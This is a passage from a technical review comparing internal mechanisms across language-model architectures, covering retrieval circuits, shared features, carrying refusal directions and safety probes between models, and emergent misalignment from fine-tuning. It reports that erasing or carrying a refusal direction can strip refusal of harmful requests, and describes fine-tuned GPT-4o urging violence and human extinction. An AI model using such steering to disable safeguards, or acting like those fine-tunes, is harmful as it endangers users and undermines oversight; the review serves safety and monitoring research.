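Arora and colleagues then corrupted the relevant key and restored the original activations at one position, between the first and second layers. If restoring them at the value recovers the correct answer, the first layer must already have moved information about the key there. This recovered the answer almost completely in the transformer and in Based. In the largest Mamba model, it left the probability of the correct answer at about 5%, and only restoring the activations at the final query helped. Mamba seemed to retrieve the value directly, without first linking it to the key.

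In nine of the ten Mamba checkpoints that had learned the task to any real extent, the first layer's convolution moved information about the key to the token after the value. Mamba models trained without the convolution could not learn the task.

| Architecture | What links key and value | Where it stores the link | What looks up the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Attention head | At the value | Attention head in a later layer |
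| Based | Short convolution | At the value | Simplified attention in a later layer |
| Mamba | Short convolution | Usually one token after the value | Recurrent state in the same layer |

The link is one token late in these models, as it was in Wang and colleagues' model. But these models were trained only on artificial pairs, not on the Pile, so shared training text can't be the cause. The off-by-one motif therefore probably comes from Mamba's design, which makes it reasonable to predict in another Mamba model but not in a transformer.

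Mamba did not need convolutions for a second task, in which the key and value did not have to be adjacent. Arora and colleagues compare this task to the sentence "John had chicken and Mary had pork", where a question about who ate the chicken requires linking "chicken" to "John". Without convolutions, Mamba still learned the task well, giving the correct answer an average probability of 93.4%. It used a two-layer circuit that stored the link at the value, much like a transformer's. All the successful designs linked the pair and then looked it up, but which component made the link depended on the architecture and the task.

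### Retrieval in larger models

Small models trained on artificial tasks may not resemble models trained on ordinary text. *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (Bick, Xing and Gu, 2025) examines models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. To answer, a model has to identify the right option and retrieve its letter from the prompt.

A transformer and two state-space models answered multiple-choice questions in the same two stages. A "gather" head first condenses each option into its last token, the line break. An "aggregate" head at the end of the prompt then compares these summaries and passes on the one that fits the question. In the transformer, Llama-3.1-8B, with its later layers removed, one head of each kind was enough for 66% accuracy. Disabling either head reduced accuracy to about 25%, which is chance level.

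The state-space models did this less precisely. Their heads also picked up information from neighbouring tokens, and the models needed more heads. With one aggregate head, the reduced Llama kept 98% of its MMLU score. Llamba-8B needed two heads to keep 95%, and Falcon-Mamba-7B needed four to keep 86%.

Llamba adds little evidence of convergence because its developers made it by distilling Llama, and its gather and aggregate heads are in the same two layers as Llama's. Falcon-Mamba is a better independent case, so the three models provide about two separate cases. Falcon-Mamba's heads are at a similar relative depth to Llama's, in layers 35 and 36 of 64.

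Llamba is more useful for identifying what recurrence does badly. Bick and colleagues built a version in which each layer was trained separately to copy the corresponding Llama layer. It scored 64% on tests of knowledge, against Llama's 69%, but only 33% on MMLU, against 67%. They then put Llama's original layers back one at a time. Most replacements barely changed the MMLU score or lowered it, but restoring layer 17, which contains the aggregate heads, raised it to 50%. Restoring only one head in that layer raised it to 44%.

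The results of Bick and colleagues conflict less with those of Arora and colleagues than the Bick paper suggests. Bick and colleagues attribute the conflict to the difference between shallow models on artificial tasks and large models on real ones. But if we count the convolution as the component that links related tokens, both papers describe a first step that brings those tokens together and a second that looks up the result. They disagree mainly about how similar the components are, and "gather and aggregate" is broad enough to cover quite different ones.

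### What hybrids delegate to attention

Hybrid models show which component performs a function when both attention and recurrence are available. Bick and colleagues found that disabling aggregation in nine of Zamba2-7B's attention heads lowered MMLU accuracy from 64.3% to 34.9% but did not change results on tests of knowledge. *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval* (2025) reports that two other hybrids, RecurrentGemma and Jamba, failed completely at retrieval without attention but were almost perfect with only 15% of their attention heads. The paper concludes that retrieval depends exclusively on attention.

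Later work contradicts the word "exclusively". In *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026), removing either the attention layers or the recurrent layers reduced two small hybrids to near chance on MMLU. This test is crude because removing every layer of one kind may damage the whole model. In *Balancing Memory Pathways* (2026), removing attention from Qwen3.5 did more harm to answers that required retrieval, while removing the recurrent layers did more harm to general text prediction.

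Two studies from late 2026 identify what the recurrent layers contribute to retrieval. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (Zeng, Feng and Chen, 2026) gave hybrids a dictionary of eight pairs, such as "mango=wood", and asked for the value of one key. In Qwen3.5-9B, an attention layer looks up the answer, but the recurrent layers just before it determine which entry it looks for. When Zeng and colleagues copied the output of those recurrent layers at the last token of a prompt about one key into a prompt about another, the model gave the value of the first key in 99 of 100 pairs of prompts. Copying the output of any other group of recurrent layers had no effect.

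Removing those layers altogether reduced the attention layer's focus on the correct entry from 0.83 to 0.06, but accuracy stayed at 100% because later attention layers compensated. Removing the first group of recurrent layers destroyed retrieval, but it also destroyed the model's ability to predict ordinary text. A simple linear map applied to each token separately could replace that group with no loss of retrieval accuracy. A study that relied only on removal could therefore have missed the layers that direct retrieval and given too much credit to the first group.

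Zeng and colleagues also replaced the equivalent layers in Granite-4.0-H, whose recurrent layers use Mamba-2, with those from Qwen3.5, which uses Gated DeltaNet. Retrieval accuracy returned to between 0.92 and 0.94 without any change to either model's weights. Swapping layers is a more direct test of shared function than comparing diagrams, as long as the mapping between the two models' activations can't do the task by itself. The layout differs in larger Qwen3.5 models, where several groups of recurrent layers perform this function together.

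Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026), in *The Key Handoff*, studied questions that require two retrievals. If the ball belongs to Alice and Alice is in the garden, a model has to work out "Alice" before it can answer where the ball is. They copied the activations at the last token from one story into another, arranged so that different explanations predict different answers:

| What the copied activations carry | Predicted answer |
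|---|---|
| The finished answer from the first story | Office |
| The key, "Alice" | Garden, where Alice is in the second story |
| The position of the fact in the first story | Kitchen, which the second story mentions at that position |
| None of these | No preference for any of the three over the hall |

All twelve models in the study, both hybrids and transformers, carried the key until an attention layer turned it into an answer. In the hybrids that alternate attention and recurrent layers, the recurrent layers helped carry the key to that point. Nemotron-H has attention in only 4 of the 28 layers that combine information across tokens, but those four accounted for 95% of the conversion into an answer.

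Recurrent layers sometimes perform a lookup too. Kale and colleagues changed a fact in the memory of the recurrent layers that follow the last attention layer. In four of seven hybrids, this raised the odds of the matching answer by a factor of 1.3 to 2.7. Neither architecture nor training explained which hybrids showed this effect, so researchers would have to test for it in each new model.

Recurrent layers also carry information that has little to do with exact recall. In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3.5 and Falcon-H1 on a text, then kept only attention's record of it or only the recurrent state. With only attention's record, the models kept 64–98% of their accuracy at exact retrieval but answered in the right language just 1% of the time. When they had only the recurrent state, their retrieval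 accuracy fell to zero, but they answered in the right language 70–80% of the time and kept some of the persona. When the researchers combined attention's record of one text with the recurrent state from another, the answer took its content from the first and its language from the second.

Across these architectures, the steps of linking, carrying and looking up recur more reliably than the components that perform them. If a model has attention, that is usually where exact lookup happens. The claim that "language models retrieve by linking and then looking up" is therefore fairly likely to hold for a new architecture, but a claim about particular heads or token positions needs evidence from models of the same design.

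### Features in transformers and state-space models

Wang and colleagues also compared features by training an SAE with 24,576 features on every layer of Pythia-160M and of the 130-million-parameter Mamba. For each Pythia feature, they searched all the Mamba SAEs for the feature with the highest activation correlation over a million tokens. Because that search covers almost 590,000 candidates, they used random SAEs with the same number of features active at once as a baseline.

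| Comparison | Average highest correlation |
|---|---|
| Two SAEs on the same Pythia model | 0.806 |
| Two Pythia models with different seeds | 0.725 |
| Pythia and Mamba | 0.681 |
| Pythia and random SAEs | Below 0.196 |

Across the three rows, changing the model's seed lowered the average by 0.081, and also changing the architecture lowered it by only another 0.044. For more than 60% of Pythia's features, the best match in Mamba was within 0.05 of the best match in the other Pythia model. Matching features also tended to be at the same relative depth. All the averages were higher for models with 2.8 billion parameters, including 0.792 between Pythia and Mamba and 0.847 between two Pythia models. Individual neurons matched much less closely, averaging 0.291 between the two small models.

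This is good evidence that the two architectures have many features in common, but much of the agreement is between simple features. Pairs with correlations near 1 mostly responded to a single token, such as a punctuation mark or a digit. Heap and colleagues found features like these in transformers with random weights, so two untrained models might share many of them. Wang and colleagues' random SAEs don't control for this, but an untrained Mamba would. Features for more complex ideas had lower correlations, both between architectures and between seeds. This may be because two features with the same theme respond most strongly to different examples.

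A third architecture, RWKV, is a recurrent design that borrows some ideas from transformers. Its average correlations with Pythia and Mamba ranged from 0.49 to 0.71, depending on the pair and the direction of the search. RWKV and Mamba matched each other less well than Mamba matched Pythia, so similarity does not simply depend on whether a model is recurrent.

In September 2026, Nagaraj, Joshi and Kunder, in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, with a fourth colleague, reported much closer agreement. They compared one middle layer of the same small Mamba with one of Pythia-70M, on 10 million tokens of Wikipedia. Their measure was the Jaccard similarity, which for two features is

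$$J = \frac{\text{number of tokens that activate both}}{\text{number of tokens that activate at least one}}$$

For 12,285 of Mamba's 12,288 features, the best match in Pythia had a $J$ above 0.35. Nagaraj and colleagues call these features aligned and describe the two models as "virtually identical" for 99.98% of their features.

The data don't support that description. The highest $J$ for any feature was 0.41, so even the best-matched pair were active together on fewer than half of the tokens that activated either feature. The researchers chose the threshold of 0.35 after seeing the scores, and they had no random baseline. Two unrelated features, each active on 52% of tokens, would also have a $J$ of 0.35. Most SAE features should be active far less often than that, but without a baseline we can't tell how much of the score is due to chance. Wang and colleagues' figures are smaller but are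 better evidence because they come with a floor and a ceiling.

Nagaraj and colleagues also looked for features found only in Mamba, and three fell below their threshold. One responded to the "External links" heading near the end of Wikipedia articles, and another to the slashes in web addresses. The third responded to times in tables, slashes, hyphens and capital letters in foreign words, while its closest match in Pythia responded only to the line break after a time in a table. Nagaraj and colleagues suggest that Mamba uses some of these features to reset its state at document boundaries, and that its limited memory forces it to combine unrelated formatting details.

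Both ideas are worth testing, but there is a simpler explanation for the mixed feature. The Mamba SAE had 12,288 features and the Pythia SAE had 32,768, so the smaller dictionary may have combined details that the larger one could separate. The larger dictionary also gave each Mamba feature more chances to find a match. Nagaraj and colleagues acknowledge both problems. To show that a feature is specific to Mamba, researchers would need dictionaries of equal size, several SAE seeds for each model and a test of what the feature does. Wang and colleagues could not identify any feature specific to one architecture.

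### Other training objectives

Evidence about training objectives is thin because all the comparisons in this section involve models that learned to predict the next token, or to copy a model that did. Simon and colleagues' review includes reports of similar representations across objectives, but this doesn't establish that the models use the same circuits.

The two main alternatives for text are masked and diffusion language models. A masked model such as BERT learns to fill in hidden tokens using the text on both sides. A diffusion language model typically starts with all tokens hidden and fills them in over several rounds.

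The training objective could affect the form of the induction circuit. Suppose "urs" is hidden in one of two mentions of "Dursley". A next-token model can use only the "D" before it and has to find an earlier mention. A masked model can use the "D", the "ley" or both, and the other mention may come later in the text. Copying from a matching passage would still be useful, so some circuit for it seems likely. But a previous-token head is only one of several ways to find the match, so the circuit is less likely to take the same form. In the first rounds of a diffusion model, the neighbouring tokens may be hidden as well. Features that depend mainly on how often words occur, such as the Fourier spikes for numbers, should be less sensitive to the objective.

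These predictions are inferred from constraints, so a finding from a next-token model should count as untested in a masked or diffusion model until someone checks it there. Researchers could train small transformers on the same text with the same tokenizer, some to predict the next token and some to fill in masked tokens. They could then compare features as Wang and colleagues did, using models trained from different seeds as the upper baseline and untrained networks as the lower one, and test how each model copies repeated text.

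Changing the objective usually changes other things too. Masked models can attend to later tokens, and they are often trained to predict only a fraction of the tokens in each text. Researchers could train a third group of models to fill in hidden tokens while attending only to earlier ones. If these models' circuits resembled those of the next-token models, the direction of attention would probably matter more than the objective.

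## Carrying a safety tool to a new model and testing it

Even if both of the safety team's models distinguish attacks from legitimate security work, the team can't use the old probe unchanged in the new model. The two models' activation vectors may differ in length, and the same coordinate can represent something different in each. The team can either build a native tool by repeating the original procedure in the new model, or transfer the old tool using a learned map between the two models' activations. Much of the evidence on this choice comes from studies of the refusal direction.

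### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. In each one they found a single direction that controlled refusal. Adding it to the activations made the model refuse harmless requests, and erasing it stopped the model from refusing harmful ones. The usual way to find such a direction is to subtract the model's average activation on harmless instructions from its average on harmful ones:

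$$r = \bar{h}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{h}_{\text{harmless}}$$

All 13 tools were native to their models. The same approach worked in every model but produced a different vector each time, so these results don't show whether one model's vector would work in another.

Later work suggests that refusal involves more than one direction. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) built 11 directions from different kinds of request that a model should decline, including harmful, incomplete and impossible ones. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly at right angles. Yet adding any of the 11 directions raised refusal of harmful and harmless prompts in almost the same way. The refusals differed in style, for example by citing a policy or asking for missing information.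 Erasing the direction for harmful requests nearly eliminated refusal of those requests, but the models still refused about 30–50% of the requests in several other categories. According to *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026), even five directions together don't capture refusal in general contexts. From here on, "the refusal direction" means the one for harmful requests.

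### Rebuilding a tool or carrying it

Rebuilding a refusal direction in a new model takes little data. *Turning the Spell Around* (Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues, 2025) built one in each of nine chat models from 50 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions, then used it to strengthen refusal permanently. In Yi-6B-Chat, refusal of harmful requests rose from 81.3% to 99.5%, while compliance with harmless ones fell only from 99.6% to 97.7%. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, refusal rose from 90.4% to 99.3%, but compliance with harmless requests fell from 98.6% to 91.4%. Because the same method reduced harmless compliance more in one model than in another, a rebuilt tool needs to be tested in each new model.

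Carrying is more attractive when labelled examples are scarce or unsafe to handle. It usually has three steps:

1. Run both models on the same unlabelled prompts and record the activations, $x$ in the source model and $y$ in the target.
2. Find the linear map that best predicts $y$ from $x$, with a penalty on large weights. This is called ridge regression.
3. Apply the map to the source model's tool and use the result in the target.

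The last step depends on the tool. A steering direction is a displacement, so it goes forward through the map from source to target. A probe $w$ turns an activation into a score, so it needs the target's activations translated back into the source's space. If $M$ is the map from target to source, the score for a target activation $h$ is

$$w \cdot (Mh) = (M^{\top} w) \cdot h$$

and the carried probe is therefore $M^{\top} w$. For tools that are differences between averages, researchers can also map the activations behind those averages and rebuild the tool from the results.

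### Three tools in eleven models

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, used this last method on 11 instruction-tuned models from five families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Phi and Mistral), with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Pairing each model as a source with every other as a target gave 110 ordered pairs. They carried three tools:

- A refusal direction, built from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They added it to the target and counted how many of 64 new harmless prompts the target refused.
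- A correctness direction, built from 50 labelled questions by subtracting the average activation for wrong answers from the activation for the right one. They used it to choose answers to multiple-choice questions from ARC, a test of school science, and TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.
- A sentiment probe, built from 50 positive and 50 negative film reviews.

For the first two tools, they measured how much of the native tool's effect the carried tool reproduced, which they call recovery:

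$$R = \frac{E_{\text{carried}} - E_0}{E_{\text{native}} - E_0}$$

$E$ is the refusal rate or the accuracy with each tool, and $E_0$ is the same quantity without a tool. Suppose a model refuses 2% of harmless prompts without a tool, 82% with its native direction and 42% with a carried one. Recovery is then 40/80, or 50%. Sentiment results are reported as accuracy, because some native probes did little better than chance and would have made the ratio unstable. The native probes averaged 89.5% accuracy.

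| Prompts used to fit the map | Refusal recovery | ARC recovery | TruthfulQA recovery | Sentiment accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 54% | 16% | 77% | 81.7% |
| Ordinary questions and relevant prompts | 102% | 88% | 98% | 89.6% |
| Ordinary questions and similar prompts from other datasets | 88% | 73% | 82% | 88.6% |
| Grade-school mathematics only | 2% | −66% | 15% | 57.5% |
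| Ordinary questions, with a random source direction | 0% | −149% | −3% | 47.5% |

A negative value means that the target chose answers less accurately with the carried tool than without it. For refusal, the relevant prompts were 256 harmful and 256 harmless unlabeled instructions, but 16 of each were enough for full recovery. In one example, Llama-3.1-70B was asked to name three jobs in computer programming. It answered normally with a direction carried from Qwen2.5-7B through the map for ordinary questions. When the direction was carried through the better map, the model replied that it couldn't help with that information, exactly as it did with its native direction.

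Once the map included relevant prompts, the choice of models hardly mattered for refusal. Recovery was 102% both within and between families. The smallest model's direction steered Llama-3.1-70B with 101% recovery, and the reverse transfer reached 96%. The source model did matter on ARC, where every source with at least 2.6 billion parameters averaged 86% or more, while results for the two smaller ones ranged from −25% to 89% across targets.

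Armstrong and colleagues got the 102% recovery by comparing refusal at one strength per target, the lowest at which the native direction made the target refuse half of the harmless prompts. Over the full range of strengths, recovery was 95%, so the 102% doesn't mean that carried directions are better than native ones. They also excluded Mistral-7B as a target for refusal because it rarely refused even harmful prompts, which left 100 pairs.

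The carried tools used no labels from the target model, but the experiment needed some. It used the target's native direction to set the strength and, for Qwen2.5-72B, to choose the layer, because that model's native direction didn't work at the layer planned for all the models. A team with no labelled prompts would have to choose the strength and layer some other way.

Carried directions also suppressed refusal of harmful prompts. When the map included relevant prompts, the carried directions recovered 82% of the native direction's effect, and they matched it in a variant of the test. Portable tools can therefore weaken safeguards as well as strengthen them, although anyone with the necessary access to a model could also find its native direction.

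### How coverage limits a map

A map can translate only the kinds of differences found in its training prompts. Grade-school math problems hardly vary in harmfulness, so a map fitted on them contains no information about where the target model represents harmfulness. Armstrong and colleagues turn this idea into a coverage score.

Let $\delta$ be the source tool, written as a difference between two average activations. Suppose that the target's activations really are a linear function of the source's, $y = xA + b$, plus random noise. The native tool is then $\delta A$ on average. Ridge regression doesn't recover $A$ exactly, because its penalty $\lambda$ shrinks the map in directions where the training prompts vary little. If $s_i$ is the total squared variation of those prompts along direction $i$, the map keeps only this fraction of the tool's component in that direction:

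$$\frac{s_i}{s_i + \lambda}$$

The coverage score $c$ is the length of the tool after this shrinkage, divided by its original length. If $a_i$ is the tool's component along direction $i$,

$$c = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_i a_i^2 \left(\frac{s_i}{s_i+\lambda}\right)^2}{\sum_i a_i^2}}$$

Suppose a refusal direction has a component of 3 along a direction for the style of a request and 4 along a direction for harmfulness. Ordinary questions vary a lot in style ($s = 9$) but barely in harmfulness ($s = 0.25$). If $\lambda = 1$, the map keeps 90% of the first component and 20% of the second. The refusal direction shrinks from (3, 4) to (2.7, 0.8), so its length falls from 5 to about 2.8 and $c$ is 0.56. It also points 37° away from the original and mostly represents style.

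If we add harmful and harmless prompts until $s$ is 9 for harmfulness too, the map keeps 90% of both components, which gives (2.7, 3.6) and a score of 0.9. This tool points in the same direction as the original. Researchers rescale a carried direction before using it, so shrinking both components equally does no harm, and the score can make a map look slightly worse than it is.

Armstrong and colleagues prove that the angle $\theta$ between the expected carried and native tools satisfies

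$$\sin\theta \leq \kappa\sqrt{1-c^2}$$

where $\kappa$ is at least 1 and depends on how unevenly $A$ stretches different directions. If $\kappa$ is 1, a score of 0.995 limits the angle to about 6°. If $\kappa$ is 10, the same score guarantees almost nothing.

| Prompts used to fit the map | Refusal: coverage | Refusal: recovery | TruthfulQA: coverage | TruthfulQA: recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
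| Grade-school mathematics only | 0.46 | 2% | 0.32 | 15% |
| Ordinary questions | 0.88 | 54% | 0.64 | 77% |
| With similar prompts from other datasets | 0.96 | 88% | 0.73 | 82% |
| With the fewest relevant prompts tested | 0.97 | 103% | 0.77 | 90% |
| With all the relevant prompts | 0.995 | 102% | 0.93 | 98% |

Coverage and recovery rose together for both tools. Across more than 16,000 runs, their rank correlation was between 0.67 and 0.71 for refusal and correctness, and 0.45 for sentiment. But a coverage score that is high enough for one tool may be too low for another. The correctness direction recovered 77% of its effect on TruthfulQA at a coverage of 0.64, while the refusal direction recovered only 54% at 0.88. Coverage also does not help to choose between source models when the map's prompts stay the same.

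To choose a source, Armstrong and colleagues put the map's predicted activations into the target and measured how much the target's next-token predictions changed. With the map for ordinary questions, picking the source that changed these predictions least raised average refusal recovery from 54% to 67%. Picking the best source in hindsight would have given 80%.

Relevant prompts also have to be in the right format. The ordinary questions included 600 from ARC, but the correctness direction recovered only 16% of its effect there. That direction works on activations for a question followed by a possible answer, and the map was fitted on questions alone. For the cyberattack monitor, a map fitted on single requests may also fail if the monitor must judge long conversations.

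### What transfer implies about mechanism

Armstrong and colleagues regard the transfer of the refusal direction as evidence that the models share a mechanism. The results count against one other explanation, inherited weights, because recovery was the same between families as within them. Shared training data is harder to rule out, because all 11 models are transformers trained on large and probably overlapping collections of text, and no experiment varied the data.

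Another worry is that the map itself creates the match. Sutter and colleagues showed that a sufficiently flexible map can align almost any network with any algorithm. Even simple maps can mislead if researchers train them to do well on a task. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) reports that joining the early layers of one image classifier to the later layers of another produced a network that exploited pixel patterns the original networks had never encountered.

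Armstrong and colleagues have good evidence against this explanation in their case. Their maps were linear and were fitted only to predict the target model's activations. Random source directions passed through the same kind of map had almost no effect on refusal. A more flexible, nonlinear map fitted on ordinary questions recovered 54% of refusal steering, the same as the linear map, so the result doesn't depend on the map's flexibility.

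However, training the map on harmful and harmless prompts makes the refusal test easier to pass than it looks. The map can then predict the target's average activation for each kind of prompt, and the difference between those averages is the target's native refusal direction. The source only has to distinguish harmful from harmless prompts linearly, even if it doesn't use that distinction to refuse.

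A direction that barely controls refusal in one model can apparently control it in another. Mistral-7B refused only 9% of harmful prompts, and its own direction made it refuse only 20% of harmless ones, but Armstrong and colleagues kept it as a source. In the test with 16 prompts of each kind, 97% of the 500 runs recovered at least 80%. Mistral was the source in 50 of the 500, so most of its transfers must have succeeded.

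The 102% figure is therefore strong evidence that these models share a representation of harmfulness, but weaker evidence that they share the steps from harmfulness to refusal. The 54% figure is a better indication of how far the models correspond in general, because that map was made using only ordinary questions. Similar refusal rates in two models also can't establish that the directions have the same function, since Joad and colleagues found that 11 different directions in one model produce nearly the same rates.

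For probes, the gap between the information a model contains and the information it uses can be even wider. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, trained probes to predict from one model's activations whether it would solve a reasoning problem. On other models the probes were 66% accurate, slightly better than the 62.9% from always guessing the more common outcome. Erasing the information the probes relied on changed only 1.5–5.5% of answers. Armstrong and colleagues never used their correctness and sentiment tools to steer, so the tools' success doesn't show that any target model uses the information.

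High overall similarity scores also don't show that a tool will work on a new model. Armstrong and colleagues report an average score of 0.84 between their models on CKA, which compares the geometry of two sets of activations, and 0.01 when they shuffled the prompts. Shuffling controls for chance, but not for similarity that comes from the architecture and the input text. Usama and Chang found that untrained models scored 0.864 with one another and trained ones only 0.612. A forum post, *Tested activation similarities across different LLM families*, reports scores of at most about 0.22 between small models from different families after a correction for bias, compared with 0.91 between two Llama models. Because scores vary so much between set-ups, a causal test with controls is more informative than a high score.

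### Other transfer studies

Earlier experiments on carrying interventions were smaller. According to Armstrong and colleagues, Oozeer and colleagues (2025) used models of up to 3 billion parameters and carried steering vectors between them for refusal and for removing backdoors (hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off). They fitted their maps on each task's own data, and the coverage results suggest that this makes transfer easier. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025), by contrast, SAEs needed further training after the move.

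Agarwal (2026) tested all 20 ordered pairs of five models and reported that transfer got worse below about 1.7 billion parameters. But Armstrong and colleagues' two smallest targets, both below that size, recovered 97% and 102% of refusal steering with relevant prompts in the map. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) gives Agarwal's overall success rates as 71.0% for carried directions, 68.0% for native ones and 65.7% for the baseline. The difference between the first two was not statistically significant. The carried directions would score 230% on the recovery formula because the native ones improved on the baseline by only 2.3 percentage points. This is why Armstrong and colleagues required each target's native refusal direction to raise refusal by at least 30 points.

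Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared how well probes and steering directions transfer between three models, using maps fitted on neutral text. Transferred probes for truthfulness and sentiment kept 81–91% of the native probes' above-chance performance. Transferred steering directions kept 44–93% of the native directions' effect and did worse than the probes in 11 of 12 comparisons. Nine of the 12 were inconclusive by thresholds set in advance, so the difference is only a tendency.

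One of the models tested, Qwen3.5-9B, is a hybrid, and probes transferred between it and the two transformers about as well as between the transformers themselves. This suggests that transfer doesn't require a pure transformer. These studies didn't test transfer for models with no attention, such as Mamba.

Sadeghi and Becker also found that a model's best probe was not its best steering direction. For truthfulness, steering with the best probe changed the model's answers only 21–64% as much as steering with the difference between averages, when both disturbed unrelated text equally. A team that wants to detect attacks and also make the model refuse them should test a separate tool for each task.

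In *Do Models Share Safety Representations?* (2026), Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues carried safety directions from language models to image and video generators. They built each direction from pairs of safe and unsafe prompts, and fitted the maps between models on harmless text only. The table gives the share of images that automatic detectors flagged as unsafe. For these tests, they used a ridge map from Llama-3.1-8B.

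| Image generator | No steering | Native direction | Carried direction | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flux1-Schnell | 30.7% | 8.5% | 11.0% | 28.1% |
| Flux1-Dev | 28.6% | 9.6% | 12.4% | 29.9% |
| Qwen-Image | 38.4% | 16.3% | 17.1% | 22.2% |
| Z-Image-Turbo | 30.4% | 9.1% | 10.5% | 17.1% |

Recovery in these four generators was 85–96%. But in Qwen-Image and Z-Image-Turbo, a random direction achieved 73% and 62% of the native reduction. It also made the images match their captions less closely, so it may have reduced unsafe content partly by degrading the images. The two Flux models are much better evidence because the random direction had almost no effect on them.

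The step from text to images is also smaller than it sounds, because Poppi and colleagues steered the part of each image generator that processes the text prompt. In the Flux models, this part is T5, which was trained to fill in missing passages instead of predicting the next token. The result is therefore some evidence that a safety direction can transfer between models with different training objectives.

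In *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*, Liu and Sreedhar found that a direction for cognitive biases controlled an instruction-tuned model but did not transfer cleanly even to a closely related model that had learned to reason by distillation. Syed (2026) found that a misalignment direction carried to a new model changed behaviour only about as much as random controls did.

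### A test protocol

The safety team should usually start by rebuilding the probe on the new model. Whether a request is an attack depends on the request, not the model, so the team can reuse its old labelled prompts. For refusal, Armstrong and colleagues found that rebuilding works about as well as carrying a direction over from another model. A native direction, meaning one built in the new model itself, recovered 97% of the full native effect when built from 16 prompts of each kind. A direction carried over using the same prompts recovered 103%.

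Carrying a tool to a new model is more useful when the old prompts are no longer available, or when the labels depend on the model, as with a probe that predicts whether a model knows an answer. It can also help when there are few labels. A sentiment probe carried over using 10 unlabelled reviews was 9 points more accurate than one built directly on the new model from 10 labelled reviews.

Either way, the team needs some labelled prompts for testing. A reasonable procedure for a carried probe is:

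1. Decide in advance which requests the probe must catch, how many false alarms are acceptable and what result would lead to rejection.
2. Keep separate prompts for building the probe, fitting the map and testing. The test prompts should come from different sources and include borderline requests, other languages and attempts to disguise an attack.
3. Fit the map on unlabelled prompts of the kind and format that the probe will meet in use. Calculate the coverage score, and add prompts if it is low.
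4. Build a native probe in the new model as a reference. If it fails, stop, because there is no working effect for the carried probe to recover.
5. Test the carried probe against a random direction in the new model and a random source direction carried through the same map. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) adds a useful third control, a map fitted after shuffling which items correspond.
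6. Repeat the transfer with several random selections of prompts. Armstrong and colleagues' weakest run with 16 prompts of each kind recovered only 44% of refusal steering, although the average was 102%.

For a steering tool, the team should also measure how much steering changes the model's predictions on unrelated text. It should then compare directions carried over from the original model with directions found in the new one, at strengths that change those predictions by the same amount.

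The team could reject the carried probe if any of the following is true. The thresholds are illustrative.

| Test | Reject if |
|---|---|
| Controls | The carried probe is not clearly better than every control |
| Recovery | The lower end of the 95% confidence interval is below 80% |
| Missed attacks | The team can't show with 95% confidence that the probe catches at least 95% of attacks |
| False alarms | The probe flags more than 1% of legitimate security requests |
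| Subgroups | Any important type of attack or language fails the limits above |

Recovery alone would be too lenient a test. Suppose the native probe has an AUC of 0.96 and the carried one 0.90. Measured from chance (0.5), recovery is 0.40/0.46, or 87%. But the probability that the probe ranks a random attack below a random legitimate request rises from 4% to 10%.

The limit on missed attacks also determines how large the test must be. The team needs at least 59 attacks to show that the probe meets the limit, even if it catches all of them, because a probe that catches only 95% of attacks would catch 58 in a row slightly more than 5% of the time. The limit for subgroups requires at least 59 examples of each important type.

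If the probe carried over from the old model fails but one trained on the new model passes the same limits, the new model still represents the distinction, and the team should use the new probe. If both fail, the team has no working monitor, but it shouldn't conclude that the information is absent until it has tried other layers and better training examples.

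## Applying the procedure to misalignment caused by fine-tuning

When Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of insecure code, the model also began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it suggested violence as a quick way to get money and argued for wiping out humanity. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. Researchers have since produced it with bad medical, legal and financial advice, among other training data. They usually measure it by asking the fine-tuned model a few open-ended questions and calculating the share of answers that another model judges both coherent and harmful.

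Several groups have traced the effect to a direction in activation space, or to features that represent malicious characters. If these were the same in every model, a company that lets customers fine-tune its models could build one monitor for all of them, and perhaps use it on other companies' models too.

### Persona features and a shared direction

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause inside GPT-4o, which their employer, OpenAI, develops:

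1. Train an SAE with 2.1 million features on the model's middle layer.
2. Fine-tune GPT-4o on incorrect answers in areas such as health, law and car maintenance.
3. Run the original and the fine-tuned versions on 44 prompts, and select the 1,000 features whose average activation rose most.
4. Steer with each feature. Keep those that make the original model misaligned when added and make the fine-tuned versions less misaligned when subtracted.

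They focused on the ten strongest features. The strongest, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, responds to quotations from morally questionable characters and to prompts that ask the model to play such a character. Several of the others respond to sarcasm. The change in the toxic persona feature's activation perfectly separated the misaligned versions of GPT-4o from the aligned ones. Its activation also rose when only 5% of the training examples were bad, even though the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test.

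Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns to imitate many characters during its original training, including malicious ones. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the malicious characters because they make bad advice more likely, so the model also shows more of their other behaviour.

*Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (Soligo et al., 2025) used a simpler method. It subtracted a misaligned model's average activation on aligned answers from its average on misaligned ones. According to Wang and colleagues, adding the resulting vector to an aligned model made it misaligned, and removing it from many different misaligned models made them more aligned. Vectors from models trained on different datasets were also very similar, with most cosine similarities above 0.8.

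### What fine-tunes of one model share

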